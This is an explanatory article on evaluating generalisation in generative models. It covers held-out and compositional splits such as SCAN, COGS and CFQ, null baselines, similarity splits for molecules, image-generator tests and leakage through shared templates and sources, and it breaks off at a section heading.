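# Testing whether generative models generalise: held-out splits and null baselines

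## What it means for a generative model to generalise

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and then produces new data of the same kind. Language models produce text, image models produce pictures, and other systems propose drug molecules or choose a robot's next action. A generative model generalises if what it learned from its training examples also works on cases those examples did not cover. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) treats a generative model more abstractly, as a probability distribution over everything it could produce, and treats evaluation as measuring how close that distribution is to the true one.

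A model can score highly on new cases without having learned a general rule. The new cases may resemble the training cases so closely that the model can answer from memory, or the scoring may be so lenient that a program without the relevant ability would do nearly as well. Testers rule out the first explanation by choosing the test data carefully, and the second by comparing the model with programs that deliberately lack the ability.

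### Why generators are harder to test than classifiers

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam, and each test item normally has one right answer. The obvious measure is the share of wrong answers on fresh items, which settles close to the true error rate when there are enough items. Aiyer and colleagues point out that generative models have no agreed measure, and that finite samples cannot be used to estimate some of the natural candidates accurately. One of their examples is perplexity, a common score for language models, which gets worse when a model gives low probability to real text. A single rare document to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate the average, and a test set may or may not contain it. Bounded checks on each output, such as whether a piece of code gives the correct result, do not have this problem.

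A generative task can also have many acceptable answers. A request for a new molecule has no single correct output, so testers check general properties instead. GuacaMol, one of the molecule benchmarks reviewed in *A Systematic Evaluation of Molecule Generation Models for De Novo Drug Design* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checks, among other things, whether outputs are valid (chemically possible), unique (free of repeats) and novel (absent from the training data). A very simple method can score well on all three. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) tests AddCarbon, which adds one carbon atom to a randomly chosen known molecule. Its outputs were 100% valid, 99.94% novel and 99.86% unique, about level with ten neural-network generators in the same comparison. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato raise the possibility that the neural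 networks also mostly produce variants of known molecules, but leave the question for later work.

A generative model sampled without constraints can succeed by producing near-duplicates of its training examples, whereas a classifier has to handle whatever input it is given. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, named this failure data copying, in which the outputs lie closer to particular training examples than fresh samples from the true distribution would. Most sample-based tests of the time would have passed a model that reproduced its training set. Detecting data copying requires a second set of real data that the model never saw, to show how close new samples from the true distribution tend to fall to the training examples.

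### An example: learning to add

Addition makes the remaining terms concrete, since everyone knows the rule and nobody can dispute the answers. Take an invented case. A small text-generating model trains on additions of two-digit numbers, written as "47+38=85". There are 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99. The model trains on a random 80% of them and then faces three tests:

- The two-digit test consists of the 1,620 pairs left out of training.
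- The three-digit test consists of additions of numbers from 100 to 999.
- The ends-in-0 test consists of only those three-digit additions whose answer ends in 0, such as 347+253=600.

The training distribution is the process that generated the training examples, which here means drawing two numbers uniformly from 10 to 99. Items from the same process are in-distribution, as are all items in the two-digit test. Items from a process that differs in a stated respect are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The difference has to be stated because any two samples differ in some way. The three-digit test is OOD with respect to the length of the numbers. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) also defines OOD by length, for binary addition, with training on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and numbers of 20 or more digits counted as OOD.

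A held-out split withholds part of the data from the model for testing. As the term is used here, the test part must also differ from the training part in a stated way, which a random split does not ensure. In chemistry, Xu and colleagues note that random splits mainly measure performance on molecules similar to the training data. A scaffold split is a stricter test because the training and test molecules have different core frameworks.

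Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. If the training text included a worksheet containing 347+253=600, asking the model for 347+253 would test its memory.

A test shows that a generative model generalises only if the test differs from the training data in the respect claimed and the model scores higher than a program could without the ability.

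### Does the test differ in the respect claimed?

The random split contaminated the two-digit test with close variants of the training data. When 47+38 is in the test, 38+47 is probably in the training data, so most of the test sums are not new. A lookup table that ignores the order of the two numbers would answer about 79% of the test correctly without doing any arithmetic.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, found something similar with a more capable baseline. His program pieced answers together from the single-column steps it had observed in the training sums ("7 plus 8 with no carry gives 5, carry 1"). It got every answer right on a random 20% of two-digit additions, but none on splits that withheld particular digit combinations or sustained carrying from column to column. Combining column steps is arguably just addition as schools teach it.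 Even so, the random test shows only that the model can reuse steps it has already seen, and testing a claim about unseen steps requires a split that withholds some.

The three-digit test is better because the numbers really are longer, but they may also differ in other ways. Shintani trained a very small, one-layer language model on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. It gave the complete correct answer for 92% of sums in the familiar format, all of which it had met in training, and for almost no three-digit sums. The change of format alone was enough to make the model fail. When he wrote the old small sums in the three-digit layout, 049+007 in place of 49+07, accuracy was only 0.08%. Adding the padded layout to the training data raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44%, but accuracy on genuine three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds stayed at zero, so there was a second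 obstacle. The result shows how one score can merge two different failures, though it comes from a single-author preprint and is little evidence about large systems.

The comparison also has to cover everything the model trained on, including other tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on addition with reversed digits failed beyond the training length. Models that trained at the same time on related tasks with longer inputs could also do longer additions, often up to the length of those other tasks. These models had already seen long inputs, though not in addition problems. Saying that they "generalised to greater length" therefore overstates the result unless the claim says where they had already met that length.

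### Is the score above what a null would get?

A null baseline is a predictor, generator or agent whose design rules out the ability being tested. The tester scores it in exactly the same way as the model. AddCarbon and the lookup table both served as null baselines above.

The ends-in-0 test shows what happens without one. Its numbers are long enough, so the shift in length is real. But suppose the grader gives partial credit for each correct digit and writes every answer with four digits, so that 600 becomes 0600. One null answers 1100 to every question, because 1100 is the most common answer in the test. It is a blind baseline, meaning a null that can't see the input the task is supposed to require. A second null has learned only the last digit. It adds the final digits of the two numbers, keeps the last digit of the result, and writes 110 in front. The table gives the average scores of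 both nulls over all possible items.

| Null baseline | Three-digit test, credit per digit | Ends-in-0 test, credit per digit | Three-digit test, whole answer | Ends-in-0 test, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1100 | 23% | 45% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Correct last digit after a fixed 110 | 45% | 45% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

With credit per digit, both nulls get 45% on the ends-in-0 test. They have to, because there they give identical output. The final 0 is always right, the leading 1 is right in about 61% of cases, and each middle digit is right about one time in ten. A reader who saw only "45% on longer numbers" might conclude that the model had half learned to add. It may have learned the last column and nothing else, or it may have learned nothing and settled on a favourite answer. A model at 60% would stand 15 points above the null, and that margin is the figure to interpret. (A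 skill score expresses the margin as a share of the distance from the null to the best attainable score.)

Last digits are easy to predict in other arithmetic too. *Faith and Fate* (2023) measured how well a few input digits predict each digit of a product. For factors of two to five digits, the last digit of each factor together determine the last digit of the product. A model can therefore get that digit right for factors of any length after learning only a tiny part of multiplication.

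Scoring whole answers removes most of the problem. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* counts an answer as correct only if the entire output is correct, including its end marker. Scoring by character and scoring by whole answer can give very different results. On the padded sums, Shintani's model with the extra padded training data predicted 85% of single characters correctly when given the correct preceding characters, but got 44% of whole answers right.

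Researchers disagree about how far a high but imperfect score is evidence that a model has learned a rule. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that, on tasks with exact answers, 95% accuracy does not mean that a model has basically learned the task, since a child who understands addition does not occasionally answer that 2+2=5. That seems too strong, because people who understand addition do make mistakes on long sums, and a model might likewise have the rule but apply it unreliably. It helps to look at which items the model gets wrong. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that language models added two numbers with a shortcut that checks only one digit ahead for a carry. The shortcut is usually right for two numbers, but with four numbers carries are harder to anticipate and accuracy drops substantially. A test of two-number sums would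 barely have revealed this weakness. By the end of that year, *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) had described five-digit addition as a simple task for leading models, while citing studies on both sides of whether those models generalise or memorise.

### Generalising to a shift and noticing it

OOD generalisation means performing well on shifted data, while OOD detection means identifying that the data have shifted. Detection has a separate literature, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) surveys alongside related problems such as anomaly detection. Given 347+253, a model trained only on shorter numbers generalises if it answers 600, and detects the shift if it reports that the numbers are longer than any it trained on. Both abilities are useful, but a model can have either without the other, so a score for one is no evidence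 about the other.

A higher OOD score doesn't necessarily mean that a model generalises better. Suppose a new version of the adding model goes from 80% to 95% on two-digit sums and from 20% to 30% on three-digit sums. It may have become better at addition overall without generalising any better to longer sums. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) warns that comparisons of raw OOD scores mix these two kinds of progress, and recommends separating them. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't reliably do this, since the gap here grows from 60 points to 65 even though the model improves on both tests.

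### The GenBench vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary for shifts in natural language processing (NLP) comes from the GenBench taxonomy, which Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) set out in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. It describes a generalisation experiment on five axes: the motivation, the type of generalisation, the type of shift, the source of the shift, and its locus, meaning which stages of training and testing the shift occurs between.

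The type of shift is the most useful axis here. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and test, but the rule that gives the correct output y for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. The three-digit test is of this type. In a label shift, the inputs stay the same but the rule changes, as if "+" meant multiplication at test time. Hupkes and colleagues note that it is then unclear what would count as good generalisation, and researchers usually treat label shift as an obstacle to remove. A full shift changes both the inputs and the rule.

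Hupkes and colleagues add a category, the assumed shift, for experiments in which researchers claim that test and training data differ but neither check this nor cite anyone who did. They classified 619 experiments from 449 papers, all from one archive and with some form of "generalise" in the title or abstract, so the sample may not represent evaluation at large. Covariate shifts made up the vast majority, but the share of assumed shifts had grown over the preceding years. Assumed shifts occurred mostly where researchers tested a pretrained language model directly, without further training. Hupkes and colleagues think this is probably because the training collections are enormous and often not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test items were new to the model.

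## Deciding what to hold out and measuring how far it differs

To avoid an assumed shift, a tester has to state a claim, hold out data that fit it, and measure how far those data differ from the rest. The claim comes first because "the model generalises" is too vague to test. The adding model might generalise to unfamiliar pairs of two-digit numbers, to longer numbers, or to sums written out in words, and each claim needs different data held out.

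### Matching the split to the claim

| The model can handle... | Hold out | Success shows | Success does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples | A random sample | The model need not have met the exact item | Anything about items unlike the training data |
| New templates | Every example with certain sentence or query patterns, ignoring names | The model does more than put new names into familiar patterns | That the new patterns differ much from the old ones |
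| New entities | Every example that mentions certain people, places or proteins | The model can work without remembered facts about the entity | That it can handle new kinds of question about an entity |
| New combinations | Chosen combinations, with every part still in training | The model can recombine those parts | That it can handle new parts, or longer combinations |
| Greater length or difficulty | Everything above a cut-off | The model's method works up to the longest or hardest item tested | That it works any further |
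| New sources | Everything from certain laboratories, websites or authors | The model does not depend on the habits of its training sources | That it works for a very different kind of source |
| The future | Everything after a certain date | The model would have worked in the period that followed | That the newer items differed much from the older ones |
| New domains | A whole subject area | The model transfers between the areas tested | Which of the many differences it coped with |

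All of these except the random sample require removing whole groups from the training data. If the claim is about new proteins, every example that mentions a held-out protein has to be removed, even if the protein plays only a minor part. For an agent, the group may be a whole task or environment.

Templates and entities are easy to confuse. If the training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and the test contains "Who directed Goldfinger?", the test question puts a new entity in an old template. A model that had memorised the template and copied in the new name would pass.

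A date split copies real use, since a deployed model has always trained on past data. But newer data may not differ much from older data. If a chemistry laboratory spends two years making variants of one compound, the molecules from the second year will look a lot like those from the first. A domain split may instead change vocabulary, style, topic and difficulty all at once, which makes a failure hard to diagnose.

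The training data also have to contain enough information to determine the test answers. Nobody can work out what "jump twice" means without having come across "jump". If the training data lack that information, a low score is not evidence that the model generalises poorly.

### Holding out combinations: SCAN and COGS

Combination splits have the most developed methods, largely because of SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. The model has to translate navigation commands into actions, such as "turn left twice and jump" into LTURN LTURN JUMP. A small grammar generates all the commands, so the tester knows exactly which parts each one contains.

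In SCAN's "add jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only as a command by itself, but contains other verbs in many combinations. The test set consists of commands that combine "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice". Other splits hold out a phrase such as "jump around right", a template such as any verb followed by "around right", or all commands whose action sequences exceed a certain length.

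Splits that sound alike can differ greatly in difficulty. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) collected the scores of more than twenty models on SCAN. Two SCAN splits, "add jump" and "turn left", each hold out one primitive command. A standard Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, got 1% on "add jump" and 99.6% on "turn left". "Turn left" is probably easier because "left" still appears with other verbs in the training commands, which gives the model plenty of practice with left turns.

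*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) brought combination splits closer to ordinary English. Models translate sentences into logical formulas. The 24,155 training examples contain deliberate gaps, and the test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. Some gaps involve a word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and in the test as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Others involve sentence structure, such as how deeply clauses or phrases are nested. Training sentences nest them at most two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", while the corresponding test sentences nest them three to twelve deep.

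Small Transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads one word at a time) got 96–99% on fresh sentences from the training distribution, but averaged only 16–35% on the gaps. Almost all of their successes on the gaps came from words in new roles, and they scored zero or close to it on new structures, so the average isn't representative of either kind of gap. The models had seen only one example of each word they had to use in a new way, and accuracy rose significantly when Kim and Linzen gave them 100.

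### Measuring the difference: atom and compound divergence

The held-out combinations in SCAN and COGS reflect their designers' judgement about which combinations matter. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure how new the combinations in a test set are, whatever rule produced the split. They call the basic elements atoms and the combinations compounds. In their view, a good split keeps the atoms as similar as possible between training and test and makes the compounds as different as possible. If the atoms differed too, a low score might only mean that some of them were rare in the training data.

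The method needs data generated by a set of rules. Each rule is an atom. The rules used to generate an example form a graph that shows how they fit together, and the pieces of that graph are the compounds.

The tester works out what proportion of the training set each atom makes up, and does the same for the test set. Call these proportions p and q. The Chernoff coefficient measures how much the two distributions overlap:

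C_a(P, Q) = Σ p^a · q^(1−a)

The sum runs over all atoms. The coefficient C is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no atoms. The divergence is 1 − C. Compound divergence uses the same formula with the proportions of compounds.

The exponent a is 0.5 for atoms, which treats training and test alike. For compounds it is 0.1, because whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than its exact frequency there. If half of the training compounds never occur in the test and the other half match the test exactly, the compound divergence is only 0.07. If instead half of the test compounds never occur in training and the other half match training exactly, it is 0.46.

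#### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains the commands "walk left" and "jump right", and the test set contains "walk right" and "jump left". For simplicity, the atoms here are words and the compounds are whole commands.

Each of the four words makes up a quarter of both sets. The atom coefficient is 4 × 0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 1, so the atom divergence is 0. The two sets have no command in common, so every term in the compound coefficient is 0, and the compound divergence is 1.

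If the two test commands instead make up 10% of the training data, in equal shares, the training proportions become 45% for each original command and 5% for each test command. The atom divergence is still 0. The compound coefficient is now 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.1^0.1, or about 0.79, so the compound divergence falls from 1 to about 0.21.

With an exponent of 0.5, the divergence would have fallen only to 0.68. The low exponent makes the measure very sensitive to leaks. Even if test commands made up only 0.1% of the training data, the divergence would be about 0.50.

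The original version of this split would also be a bad test. "Walk" and "left" always occur together in its training data, so no learner could tell which word means the step and which means the turn. The divergence formula doesn't measure this problem. A real dataset also has to include the words in other commands.

#### Searching for the most different split

Real examples contain many overlapping compounds, and counting them all equally would count the same difference several times. Keysers and colleagues therefore give less weight to a compound that usually appears inside one particular larger compound. For each occurrence, they find the surrounding compound that is most likely to accompany it and subtract that probability from 1. The compound's weight in a set is the highest of these values across its occurrences in that set. A compound that always appears inside the same larger one gets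 a weight of zero.

A greedy algorithm then builds the split, starting with empty training and test sets and adding examples to them in turn. At each step, it picks the example that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck. Because it makes some choices at random, repeated runs produce different splits. For a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split, the goal is the highest possible compound divergence with atom divergence at or below 0.02.

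Keysers and colleagues applied this to SCAN and to their own dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). CFQ has 239,357 questions, such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?", which the model has to turn into database queries. Placeholders replace the names, so CFQ does not test new entities. The table compares several ways of splitting the two datasets.

| Split | CFQ, atoms | CFQ, compounds | SCAN, atoms | SCAN, compounds |
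|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Longer outputs in test | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Longer inputs in test | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.380 |
| New output patterns in test | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| New input patterns in test | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.240 |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 |

The pattern splits on CFQ show why it is worth measuring how far a test set differs from training. No question pattern in the test set occurs in training, but the compound divergence is only 0.005 because the "new" patterns consist almost entirely of familiar combinations. The MCD splits have a compound divergence of about 0.70. If the training compounds all occurred in the test set in matching proportions, a divergence of 0.70 would mean that about 74% of the test compounds, by weight, were absent from training.

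#### What models scored

In 2019, Keysers and colleagues tested three neural networks, which scored 97–99% on a random split of CFQ and 15–19% on average on the MCD splits. On SCAN, their accuracy fell from about 100% to 1–6%. Splits with intermediate divergence gave intermediate scores. On CFQ, compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while the difference in length between training and test examples explained only 11–22%.

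Two splits with the same divergence can still differ in difficulty, so testing on one MCD split is not enough. The models reached 29–37% accuracy on the first of CFQ's three MCD splits, about twice their average across the three, although all three have almost the same divergence.

Keysers and colleagues also recommend choosing a model's settings on a random split rather than on validation data from the test distribution. Settings tuned on test-like data carry information about the test, so a good score would show that the architecture can be adjusted to one known shift, which is a weaker claim than that the trained model handles unknown ones.

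Later models did much better, though not evenly. Furrer and colleagues reported in 2020 that the largest version of T5, a language model Google had pretrained on a large body of text, scored 40.9% on the CFQ splits, and 42.1% with a simplified output format. LANE, a system with a memory and separate modules for finding and solving sub-expressions, scored 100% on SCAN's MCD splits. CGPS, another specialised model, scored 98.8% on "add jump" but only 2% on SCAN's MCD splits and 7% on CFQ's, where an ordinary Transformer did better.

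*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) cites several methods with perfect or nearly perfect scores on SCAN, COGS and CFQ, but adds that many of them need extra generated training data or unusual architectures that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% on SCAN for a model that trained on randomly generated grammars and received a library of SCAN's patterns at test time. Transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer commands and new templates. A high score supports a different claim when a model gets help with SCAN's patterns than when it works them out from the training commands. Pretrained models raise a similar question, since they may have seen the held-out words during pretraining.

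Researchers still use the splits. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares two training methods on SCAN, COGS, the three CFQ splits and GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography.

#### Named gaps or maximum divergence?

Kim and Linzen object that an MCD split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, in which case a model's failure on it doesn't show what the model is unable to do. They also set a stricter condition in COGS, where the tested combinations of words and roles never occur in training. Furrer and colleagues, by contrast, prefer a single broad measure to hand-picked gaps, because the SCAN splits rank models inconsistently and researchers often report only some of them.

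The disagreement is mostly about purpose. An MCD split is useful for comparing models in general because it doesn't depend on which gap somebody chose. A named gap is better for testing a specific claim, and the tester can still calculate the split's divergences to check that the test data differs from the training data as much as the gap's description suggests.

Building an MCD split also requires knowing which rules produced each example, so the original method doesn't work on text that people wrote. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by analysing only the answers, which are formal queries with a known structure. In a query about geography, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. Their method starts from a random split and swaps examples between the training and test sets until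 no swap raises the compound divergence. Each atom has to occur at least once in training. This is looser than requiring atoms to have similar frequencies in both sets, so some failures may come from rare words. The extension matters because they found that scores on SCAN were a poor guide to scores on human-written questions.

### Similarity thresholds for molecules and proteins

Chemists and biologists usually split their data by similarity, because molecules and proteins don't come with a grammar that lists their parts. They measure how similar two items are, for instance by comparing the structural fragments in two molecules, and require that no test item has a similarity above some threshold, say 0.4, to any training item.

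Keeping the test set dissimilar from the training set is hard because A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, even when A and C have little in common. If B goes into the training set, A and C have to go there too. Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, point out that common ways around this problem have drawbacks. Butina splitting groups molecules around central examples, but two molecules at the edges of neighbouring groups can still be more similar than the threshold allows. GraphPart enforces the threshold by deleting data, so a change in score may come from the smaller dataset. A scaffold split, which separates molecules by their core framework, has no threshold to adjust.

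Their alternative links every pair of items whose similarity exceeds the threshold, and keeps all items connected directly or through others on the same side of the split. The smallest connected groups go into the test set until it is large enough. This discards no data and ensures that no test item is more similar to a training item than the threshold allows. However, test and training items can still be alike in ways that the similarity measure doesn't capture.

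#### Matching the test to expected use

A threshold of 0.4 is arbitrary, so Fernández-Díaz and colleagues repeat the training and testing at many thresholds to get a curve of performance against similarity. They then measure how similar each item in the data the model is intended for is to its closest training item, and count how many of these similarities fall near each threshold. Their score, AU-GOOD, is the average performance across the curve, weighted by those counts.

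The following invented figures show why the weights matter.

| | Low similarity | Medium similarity | High similarity | Mostly unfamiliar molecules (70/20/10) | Mostly familiar molecules (10/20/70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Model B is the better choice for a company that explores new kinds of molecule, and model A for one that refines existing drugs. Each company can find this out without retraining anything or designing a new test set, because only the evaluation weights change.

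The result depends heavily on the similarity function. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues tried many on six datasets of drug properties, and the most versatile one was best for only three of them. They recommend functions that allow a wide range of thresholds and, among those, the one for which performance rises most consistently with similarity. The second criterion is slightly circular, because if a tester picks the function that makes performance fall with distance, the fall is no longer evidence that distance makes the task harder. Comparing two models on the same curve is still reasonable.

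No follow-up experiment has yet compared the framework's estimates with performance on new molecules in actual use, as Fernández-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge. Their examples also concern models that predict properties, not ones that generate molecules. Property prediction still matters for generation, because generated molecules have to be evaluated. In *BOOM*, a benchmark for property prediction, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues argue that discovering new molecules requires accurate predictions outside the training distribution, which current models struggle to make.

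### Image generators and unseen combinations

In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) applied a combination split to image generators. Their simplest images show one shape that is a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations of features. The models trained on four of them, the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in a single feature. Of the remaining four, three differ from the nearest training combination in one feature, and the small blue triangle differs in two.

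The study compared several designs, including DiT, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, and MaskGIT, which fills in a grid of discrete codes. Classifiers trained on all eight combinations checked whether each image had all three requested features. Training on every combination is necessary because a classifier that had never seen a small blue triangle might fail to recognise one.

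DiT got 97.3% on the training combinations, 99.0% one feature away and 96.9% two features away. MaskGIT got 85.6%, 52.4% and 0.7%. A generator that picked one of the eight combinations at random would score 12.5%, and one that drew only its training combinations would score 0% on the others. MaskGIT's 0.7% is well below chance, which suggests that it was systematically drawing something else.

DiT's success depended on complete labels. When Farid and colleagues described the images in words instead of giving exact values for each feature, accuracy on the small blue triangle fell to 48.4%, and to 1.6% when the training descriptions also left out some features. The claim that diffusion models can recombine features is therefore too broad unless it states the training conditions.

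Farid and colleagues also tested photographs of faces and videos of driving. For each generated image or video, they found the most similar real one and counted how often that real example had the requested combination. The last column of the table gives the rate expected from a random choice.

| Held-out combination | DiT | MaskGIT | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, two features away from training | 27% | 21% | 12.5% |
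| Driving, right turn by day | 47% | 18% | 16.7% |
| Driving, left turn at night | 43% | 14% | 16.7% |

The 12.5% figure for faces assumes that each of the eight combinations has the same number of real photographs. Both models score above it, but not by much. With 100 generated faces per model, the gap between 27% and 21% is only about one standard error. Using the five most similar photographs widens the gap to 36% against 16%.

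For driving, Farid and colleagues describe DiT's advantage over MaskGIT as relative gains of 161% and 207%. These figures make the advantage look larger than it is, because MaskGIT scored at about chance level. Both models first see seven real frames, which usually reveal whether it is day or night, and both got the time of day right in 80–85% of cases. A stricter baseline is therefore to always keep the time of day and guess among left, right and straight on, which would score about 33%. DiT beats this baseline by 14 and 10 points. MaskGIT scores below it, because 56% of its clips that should have shown a left turn at night most resembled a right turn at night, which it had seen in training.

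### Separating the shift from harder items

Test items that differ from the training data are often also harder. Three-digit sums have more columns to get wrong than two-digit sums, and deeply nested sentences are longer than simple ones. A model could do worse on such items without failing to generalise.

An in-distribution control shows how much of a drop in score comes from the shift and how much from harder test items. The tester trains a second model of the same design on data like the test set, excluding the test items themselves, and scores both models on the same test. Suppose a model trained on two-digit sums gets 80% on two-digit sums and 20% on three-digit sums. If a control trained on other three-digit sums gets 75%, then 5 of the 60 lost points come from harder items and 55 from the shift. If the control gets 25%, then 55 points come from harder items and 5 from the shift, and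 the first model's 20% is close to the best that its design and training allow.

The control needs the same architecture, amount of training and care in tuning as the original model. Matching the number of examples can still be misleading. The adding model trained on 6,480 sums, which is 80% of all two-digit pairs, but the same number covers less than 1% of the 810,000 three-digit pairs. A control might fail simply because it had too little training data. Running a second control with more data would show whether this matters.

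Similarity splits particularly need a control. The method of Fernández-Díaz and colleagues fills the test set with the smallest groups, which contain the most unusual molecules, and their properties may be hard for any model to predict. *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph data by Gui, Li and colleagues, includes an unshifted split with every pair of shifted splits and an in-distribution test set with each shifted split. The in-distribution test set is not a sufficient control by itself, because it comes from the same side of the split as the training data and its items may be easier than those in the shifted test set. A model trained on the unshifted split can serve as the control if the tester scores it on the shifted test items that were not in its training data.

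Existing results sometimes show the most that harder items could contribute to a drop in accuracy. Each MCD test set contains about 12,000 questions, or 5% of CFQ, which are somewhat longer than the training questions. On a random split, the Transformer got 1.5% of questions wrong. Even if all those errors fell on the kind of question in an MCD test set, it would still have got about 70% of such questions right. It got about 18% right on the MCD splits, so harder questions can explain at most about a third of the drop.

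Another easy check is to see how the model scores on the hardest items in the ordinary test. Kim and Linzen did this for the deeply nested sentences in COGS, which require long outputs. On ordinary test sentences with outputs of more than 95 tokens (words or symbols), the LSTMs got 68% right and the Transformers 13%. On sentences nested more deeply than any in training, the one-directional LSTMs got 2% and the Transformers almost nothing. The comparison matches the items only by length, but it separates two failures that look identical in the main results. The LSTMs could usually handle long outputs and failed when the nesting became deeper. The Transformers already failed on most long outputs with familiar structures, so their near-zero score is much weaker evidence about nesting.

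## Finding structure that training and test sets still share

A split can hold out exactly what the tester intended and still leave the training and test sets alike in other ways. Shared structure is any regularity common to both sets that lets a model score well without the ability being tested. It usually arises because items in the two sets are duplicates or share a template, source or family.

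### Near-duplicates

The simplest leak is an identical or nearly identical item in both the training and test sets. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found this leak in a collection of about 45,000 news articles that researchers often use to train fake-news detectors. After a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

Removing the duplicates lowered a simple word-based classifier's F1 from 0.9935 to 0.9865, so memory accounted for far less than a fifth of the score. (F1 combines missed fakes and false alarms into one score, and 1 is perfect.) The classifier could evidently label most of the duplicated articles correctly without having seen them in training. On a harder task, the same amount of duplication could inflate the score much more.

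The usual sign of shared structure is that a model does far better on test items with a close match in the training data than on the rest. Verma searched only for identical text, so the real overlap may be larger. Outsiders cannot run even this search when a language model's training data is secret.

### Shared templates and generators

Test items with new content can still share their form with training items. Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) combined 18 public datasets to train detectors of malicious prompts, which request harmful content or try to override a language model's instructions. Two of the datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, contain attempts to extract a secret password, and both use the same opening instructions and password. If a detector were trained on Mosscap and tested on Gandalf, the test dataset would seem new, but every item would start with text familiar from training.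 Fomin therefore merged the two before testing.

A program that generates both the training and the test set can leave subtler patterns in both. Suppose it writes arithmetic word problems and always mentions the numbers in the order the solution uses them. A model could learn to work through the numbers from left to right and ignore the story. It would do well on problems from the same program, but its score would fall if somebody reworded them to mention the numbers in a different order without changing the answers.

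### Shared sources and annotators

All 21,417 genuine articles in the fake-news collection come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from other outlets. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a classifier can do well by recognising Reuters, without judging whether anything is true. Verma also trained a classifier on only each article's subject label, such as "worldnews". It got an F1 of 1.000, because genuine and fake articles never share a label.

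After Verma removed the obvious clues (the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates), F1 was still 0.981. Then deleting the 1,000 most informative words only lowered it to 0.926. The remaining signal was a general difference in style, which filtering out individual words can't remove.

Even when the data is split by topic, all the genuine articles in both the training and test sets come from Reuters. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random fake article as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so chance is 0.5. The best word-based classifier had an AUC of 0.9995 on a random split, 0.987 on new topics and 0.999 on later articles. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political claims, its AUC was only 0.56. LIAR's claims average 18 words, compared with 415 for the news articles, so the difference in length may explain part of the drop.

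A more capable model, the small pretrained Transformer DistilBERT, had the same problem. It beat the word-based classifier on the random split but got an AUC of 0.965 on new topics. Its F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics and 0.26 on the new topics, where it labelled almost everything fake although only 12% of the articles were. A better cut-off would have raised F1 to 0.80, but choosing one requires labelled articles from the new topics. Verma emphasises average precision, which fell by 12.9 points for DistilBERT and 5.2 for the word-based classifier. Average precision also tends to fall when fake articles become rarer, so AUC gives a fairer comparison between splits.

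Annotators can leave similar traces. If one person writes all the false statements in a dataset and often uses the word "never", a model can learn that habit and do well on everything else the same person wrote. In experiments on cells, a model can likewise score well by learning a shift common to most treatments. In all these cases, the model scores high on any split within the collection but much lower on data from elsewhere.

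### Leaving out whole datasets

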